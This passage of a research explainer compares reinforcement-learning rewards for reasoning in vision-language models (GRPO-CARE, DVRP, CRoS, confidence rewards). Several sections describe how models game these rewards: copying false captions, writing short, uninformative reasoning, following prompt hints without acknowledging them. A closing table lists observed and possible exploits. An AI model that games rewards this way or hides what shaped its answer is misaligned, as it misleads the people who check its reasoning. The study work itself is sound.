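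Accuracy can also fall from its peak and still end higher than it started. The main GRPO run, on about 30,000 problems, ended at 67.4% on We-Math, compared with 62.7% before training. The practical danger is using the reward to decide when to stop training or which model to keep. Models that went through SFT before GRPO earned less reward on the training problems, but were usually as accurate or more accurate on new ones.

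### A bonus for reasoning that supports the answer

In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) tried to reward consistency directly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on short first-person videos, each given as 16 frames plus a picture of the current moment. Given a goal, such as cleaning a pan, the model had to choose the next action. The correct answer was what the person in the video did next, and the wrong options came from the same video.

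The SEED-Bench-R1 benchmark has three levels. Level 1 has 2,432 questions from the same collection of kitchen videos as the training data. Level 2 has 923 questions about similar tasks in unfamiliar kitchens. Level 3 has 1,321 questions that extend to hobbies, recreation and work, so both the tasks and the surroundings are new.

GRPO-CARE starts with the usual rewards for accuracy and format, then adds a bonus. For each correct response, a second copy of the model, the reference, reads the video, the question and the written reasoning. It computes the average probability $p$ of the answer's tokens, capped at 0.95. The reward is

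$$R=r_{\text{acc}}+r_{\text{format}}+0.5\,r_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbf{1}[p\geq\bar p-0.01]$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ over the correct responses in the group. Wrong answers can't earn the bonus, so the model gains nothing from consistent reasoning towards a wrong answer. The reference follows the trained model slowly, moving 0.5% of the way towards it every ten steps. Chen and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty.

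Suppose four of eight responses to a question are correct, and the reference gives their answers capped probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40. The first three exceed the average of 0.775 and earn the bonus. Ignoring the format reward, these three each get an advantage of +1.15, the fourth gets +0.44, and each wrong response gets −0.98. The inconsistent fourth response is still reinforced, but less than under plain GRPO, which would give all four correct responses +1. If all eight responses are correct, plain GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, but the bonus still separates them. If six earn it, the other two get −1.73 each.

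| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 40.1% | 31.3% | not reported |
| SFT | 46.2% | 46.3% | 42.7% | not reported |
| GRPO | 52.3% | 53.2% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4% | 54.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Reward for a regenerated answer | 55.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

GPT-4.1 judged consistency by checking whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer. In one inconsistent response from the GRPO model, the reasoning supported moving a golf ball to the tee, but the answer was to hit it with the club.

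GRPO-CARE beat plain GRPO by 6.7 points on Level 3 and by 24.5 points on consistency. Removing the KL penalty accounts for 4.6 of the 6.7 points and about half of the gain in consistency. The bonus added 12.4 points on consistency but only 2.1 on Level 3, or about 28 questions, which a second training run could easily change. Without a figure for the model before training, we can't tell whether plain GRPO lowered consistency here or merely failed to raise it.

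Chen and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty harms the reasoning by keeping it close to the base model's. The penalty applies to every token, and the reasoning has many more tokens than the answer, so the penalty holds the reasoning in place while the reward changes the answer. If they are right, some of the drift in consistency under plain GRPO comes from the penalty rather than the reward. But the penalty can't be the whole cause, since Zhao and colleagues saw the drift without it.

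The regenerated-answer row gives a reason not to treat consistency as a measure of skill. In that version, the reference model wrote its own answer from the trained model's reasoning, and the trained model earned extra reward if that answer was correct. This produced the highest consistency but lower accuracy than only removing the penalty.

A model could also get the GRPO-CARE bonus without basing its answer on its reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the reference model can copy the B, and a judge will probably find the response consistent. The reference model also receives the video, so it may identify the right answer whatever the reasoning contains. The experiment shows that the reasoning and the answer agreed more often after training, but it doesn't show that the answer came to depend on the reasoning steps.

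### When consistency and robustness conflict

Zhao and colleagues used a stricter rule than GRPO-CARE, in which a correct answer with inconsistent reasoning loses only a bonus. During training, a Qwen3 language model checked each response, and a correct answer earned credit for being correct only if the chain of thought supported it.

The rule prevented the drift in consistency and generally raised the share of responses to ordinary questions that were both correct and consistent. Since a Qwen3 model also judged the final results, some of the gain could come from the model learning what that family of judges accepts. The trained models remained easy to mislead with false text.

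To deal with false text, Zhao and colleagues changed the training data. They left 60% of the spatial and counting questions as they were and split the rest equally into four groups. One group came with true captions, one with false captions, one with true openings to the reasoning, and one with false openings. They included true text because a model that saw only false captions could learn to reject every caption without checking the image.

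With this data and the ordinary reward, accuracy under false captions came close to accuracy on unaltered questions. In one example, a false caption placed some books nearer to the shelves than a lamp, but the model described the scene again and correctly chose the lamp. The training helped less against false openings, perhaps because a model tends to continue what looks like its own reasoning. Consistency still declined.

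Each change fixed one problem, but combining them made training unstable, and the model often collapsed into copying the false text it was given. In one case, the question was what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, and a false caption named celery sticks. The combined model repeated the caption as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks". The model trained on the mixed data without the consistency rule used the image and correctly answered "carrot sticks". In another case, the combined model answered a yes/no question with "right", a word it had copied from the false opening.

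The combination can favour copying the caption over examining the image. Suppose a model that examines the image answers 70% of captioned questions correctly, with consistent reasoning in 65% of those cases. A model that copies the caption is right half the time, because half the captions are true. If only accuracy is rewarded, examining the image earns 0.70 on average and copying earns 0.50. If the reasoning must also be consistent with the answer, the average for examining the image falls to 0.70 × 0.65, or about 0.46, while copying still earns 0.50 because copied reasoning always agrees with the copied answer.

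These percentages are invented, but the explanation matches the one Zhao and colleagues propose. It also suggests a remedy they didn't test, which is to use three false captions for every true one, so that copying would earn only 0.25. The model might then learn to distrust captions in general, which the true ones were meant to prevent. Their runs varied so much with the random seed that the collapse is stronger evidence that such a combination can fail than that it always will.

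### Comparing the image with damaged copies

Gao and colleagues, whose blind tests of GRPO and DAPO appeared earlier, built a training method called Differential Visual Reasoning Policy (DVRP), which is meant to make models use the image. It keeps the reward for a correct answer and adds terms to the training objective. Each step works as follows.

1. The model generates five responses from the original image, and a rule scores the answers.
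2. The procedure makes a masked copy of the image by hiding random patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It hides a patch with probability 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in medicine, where a small lesion could easily disappear.
3. It makes a second copy with random noise. The noise starts strong and fades almost to nothing by the end of training.
4. It computes how probable each token of the five responses would be with each copy in place of the original.
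5. It adjusts the model to raise the reward, to make the probabilities differ under masking and to keep them the same under noise.

The full objective is

$$J=J_{\text{GRPO}}+0.01\,D_{\text{mask}}-0.01\,D_{\text{noise}}-0.05\,(H_{\text{mask}}+H_{\text{noise}})$$

$D_{\text{mask}}$ and $D_{\text{noise}}$ are the KL divergences between the model's predictions with the original image and its predictions with each copy. $H_{\text{mask}}$ and $H_{\text{noise}}$ are the entropies of its predictions with the copies.

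In the triangle problem, suppose the model has written "the angle at A is" and gives "40" a probability of 0.9. If that probability stays the same when a patch hides the angle mark, $D_{\text{mask}}$ is zero, and the model was probably getting the number from somewhere else. If the probability falls to 0.3 and the rest goes to one other number, $D_{\text{mask}}$ is about 0.79 for that token. The objective favours this higher value.

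Gao and colleagues compared DVRP with plain GRPO and with PAPO, an earlier method that also contrasts original and masked images. They retrained all three on the same data. The general benchmarks are mostly visual mathematics:

| Method | 3B, general | 3B, medical | 7B, general | 7B, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.9% | 67.5% | 62.0% | 70.4% |
| PAPO | 53.4% | 70.9% | 63.7% | 72.4% |
| DVRP added to GRPO | 55.6% | 72.3% | 65.2% | 76.4% |

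Both perception methods beat plain GRPO at both model sizes, and DVRP beat PAPO. The medical gains were measured on test questions from the same four collections as the training questions. On two other medical benchmarks, the 7B model improved on the untrained model, from 20.1% to 24.0% on MedXpertQA and from 54.7% to 66.2% on the medical part of MMMU. Gao and colleagues give no plain GRPO result for those two, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from DVRP.

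It is also unclear which term helped. In one comparison, masking alone averages 64.0% on the general benchmarks, noise alone 63.0%, and the full method 65.2%. In another, masking at 0.6 and noise at its strongest setting each match the full method to the decimal on all six benchmarks. The two comparisons can't both be right if "alone" means the same thing in each.

More seriously, Gao and colleagues ran their blank-image and text-only tests on the GRPO and DAPO models but not on the DVRP ones, so DVRP's higher accuracy is compatible with better use of the image but doesn't establish it. They also had Gemini 3 Pro assess the reasoning on 50 problems, and they report better visual grounding for DVRP but give no counts. Some of the published GRPO errors aren't visual. On one geometry problem, the GRPO model correctly calculated a length of 15 but chose the option for 10. A reward for consistency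 between the reasoning and the answer addresses that mistake more directly than a reward term based on masked images.

With masked images, the untrained 7B model's average on the general benchmarks fell from 42.9% to 27.5%. The GRPO model lost only 2.2 points with blank images. GRPO may have made the model less dependent on the image, but masking and blanking are different tests. A model can misread a half-hidden diagram, while a blank image may lead it to work from the text.

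The added terms apply to every response, including wrong ones, and they reward any change in the predictions. If the hidden patches cover only the empty margin of a scan, the model is still rewarded for changing its prediction about the stomach. Gao and colleagues added the entropy term because a model could otherwise satisfy the comparisons by spreading its probability evenly over many tokens. But when a patch hides the only evidence, a medical model should be uncertain, and the term instead favours a confident prediction of something else.

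### Rewarding dependence on the written steps

A reward could also target step dependence. The obvious way is to turn the editing tests into rewards, by removing some steps or adding a mistake and rewarding the model if its answer changes. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that studied misleading rewards, found that models learn to game both versions. They trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on logic and number puzzles. Gemma 3 can take images, but they trained and tested it only on text.

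Under two of their rewards, early answering and CIR, the average chain of thought shrank to 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under a reward for correct answers only. The reasoning explicitly derived the final answer in just 27% and 30% of cases.

A model can make its answer sensitive to cuts in its reasoning by writing reasoning in which every step matters. It can do so more easily by writing so little of use that its answer is close to a guess and changes no matter which part is cut. On five kinds of puzzle absent from training, both models scored 34.2%, compared with 37.0% for the untrained model and 41.8% for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

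Rewarding sensitivity to inserted mistakes did less damage to accuracy (43.0%) but discouraged checking. A model that notices an error and corrects it keeps its right answer, so it loses the reward. The share of responses with phrases such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%. On one number puzzle, the share of steps in which the model tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

CRoS keeps every step and changes only the order. It splits the reasoning at line breaks and shuffles the lines twice, accepting a shuffle only if it departs far enough from the original order. A frozen copy of the untrained model then measures how probable the original answer is after each version:

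$$F=\ell(\text{original})-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell(\text{shuffle 1})+\ell(\text{shuffle 2})\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A large $F$ means that the answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order. Among the correct responses in a group, the one with the highest $F$ gets the largest bonus and the one with the lowest gets an equally large deduction. Wrong responses get neither.

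Shuffling removes the incentive to write less, because no information disappears. Responses averaged 1,762 tokens, and 74% explicitly derived the answer. Accuracy on the five new kinds of puzzle rose to 46.8%, five points (25 of 500 questions) above the model rewarded only for correct answers. At 128 attempts per problem, the CRoS model solved 89.4%, the base model 89.5%, and the model rewarded only for correct answers 87.6%. So CRoS avoided most of the loss that often appears with many attempts, but it did not solve more problems than the base model.

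Yu and colleagues argue that their score, CRoS, measures the role of the reasoning steps rather than sensitivity to content. To check this, they inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different points in the reasoning. CRoS ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, the early-answering score from 0.25 to 0.68, and the inserted-mistake score from 0.36 to 0.54. CRoS had the narrowest range in absolute terms, but it is used to rank responses within a group, so only relative differences matter. Its highest value is 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 1.5 times for the inserted-mistake score.

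Order can also matter for reasons unrelated to logic. If a shuffle moves the line "so the angle is 70" from the end to the middle, a model that copies the last number in the text will give 70 a lower probability. Good reasoning also doesn't always depend on order. A radiologist might list three findings that independently support a diagnosis, and shuffling them should change nothing. On medical images, CRoS could reward such a list less than sentences that merely refer back to one another.

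When a hint in the prompt changed its answer, the trained model acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model and 18.8% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. But it also followed hints more often, with a sycophancy score of 0.218, up from 0.106 before training. If that score is the share of questions on which a hint changed the answer, the trained model followed a hint without acknowledging it on about 14% of questions, compared with about 8% for the untrained model. It also became less likely to refuse questions that have no answer.

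### Rewarding stated confidence

Doctors need to know when to distrust a medical VLM, but ordinary GRPO does not reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, trained Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma 1.5 (4B) with GRPO on SLAKE's radiology questions. They compared ordinary GRPO with three methods that also reward stating confidence accurately, and with their own method, DualRead, which does not change the reward.

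DualRead freezes the GRPO-trained model and reads confidence from its internal vectors twice. Just before the model starts its response, a small network estimates whether the model can solve the question. After the answer, two more estimators predict whether that answer is right, one of them by comparing the answer's vectors with those of the image. The method then averages the before and after readings. These readings don't separate confidence in seeing from confidence in reasoning.

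The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-2B on SLAKE. The third column is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. For the last column, Xie and colleagues replaced the image with one that has a different stored answer to the same question. They measured how often confidence fell when the model went from right to wrong, counting ties as half. In both columns, 0.5 means confidence carries no information.

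| Method | Accuracy | Right against wrong | Confidence falls after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.3% | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| GRPO | 63.9% | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| RLCR (rewards confidence) | 60.8% | 0.822 | 0.533 |
| DCPO (rewards confidence) | 64.0% | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| VL-Calibration (rewards confidence) | 59.1% | 0.756 | 0.553 |
| DualRead on the GRPO model | 63.9% | 0.952 | 0.784 |

After plain GRPO, the model stated near-maximum confidence for most answers, right or wrong. The confidence rewards largely fixed this on SLAKE, though in two cases accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points. But they did little to make confidence depend on the image. A model can get much of such a reward by learning which kinds of question it usually answers correctly, without using the scan. The swap test exposes this because it keeps the question the same.

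It is also a fairer swap than CORAL's, because both stored answers belong to the same question.

DualRead's scores show that the GRPO model's internal vectors contained information about its errors, and about the image's role in them, that its stated confidence did not reflect. This finding resembles the gap between probes and answers on MedMNIST, but it holds mainly for questions like those used to fit the estimators. On six other medical collections, DualRead's score for telling right answers from wrong ones fell to 0.666, below the 0.697 of an older method that reads a single internal state.

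The table below compares the rewards. In the last column, "seen" marks behaviour observed in the experiments, and "possible" marks a design weakness that nobody has yet shown a model exploiting.

| What training favours | What improved | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Accuracy on new problems, up to a point | Learn habits that fit only the training problems (possible) |
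| Right answers that the reasoning makes likely (GRPO-CARE) | Consistency, and accuracy by a little | Restate the answer at the end of the reasoning (possible) |
| Right answers only if a judge finds the reasoning consistent | Consistency | Copy a caption or opening, if training includes them (seen) |
| Predictions that change under masking but not under noise (DVRP) | Accuracy; no test of image dependence | Change confidently whenever anything is hidden (possible) |
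| Answers that change when steps are cut | Nothing on new puzzles, where accuracy fell | Write short, uninformative reasoning (seen) |
| Answers that depend on the order of steps (CRoS, text only) | Accuracy on new puzzles, openness about hints | Write steps that refer back to one another needlessly (possible) |
| Accurate stated confidence | Separation of right from wrong answers | Judge by the type of question and not the image (possible) |
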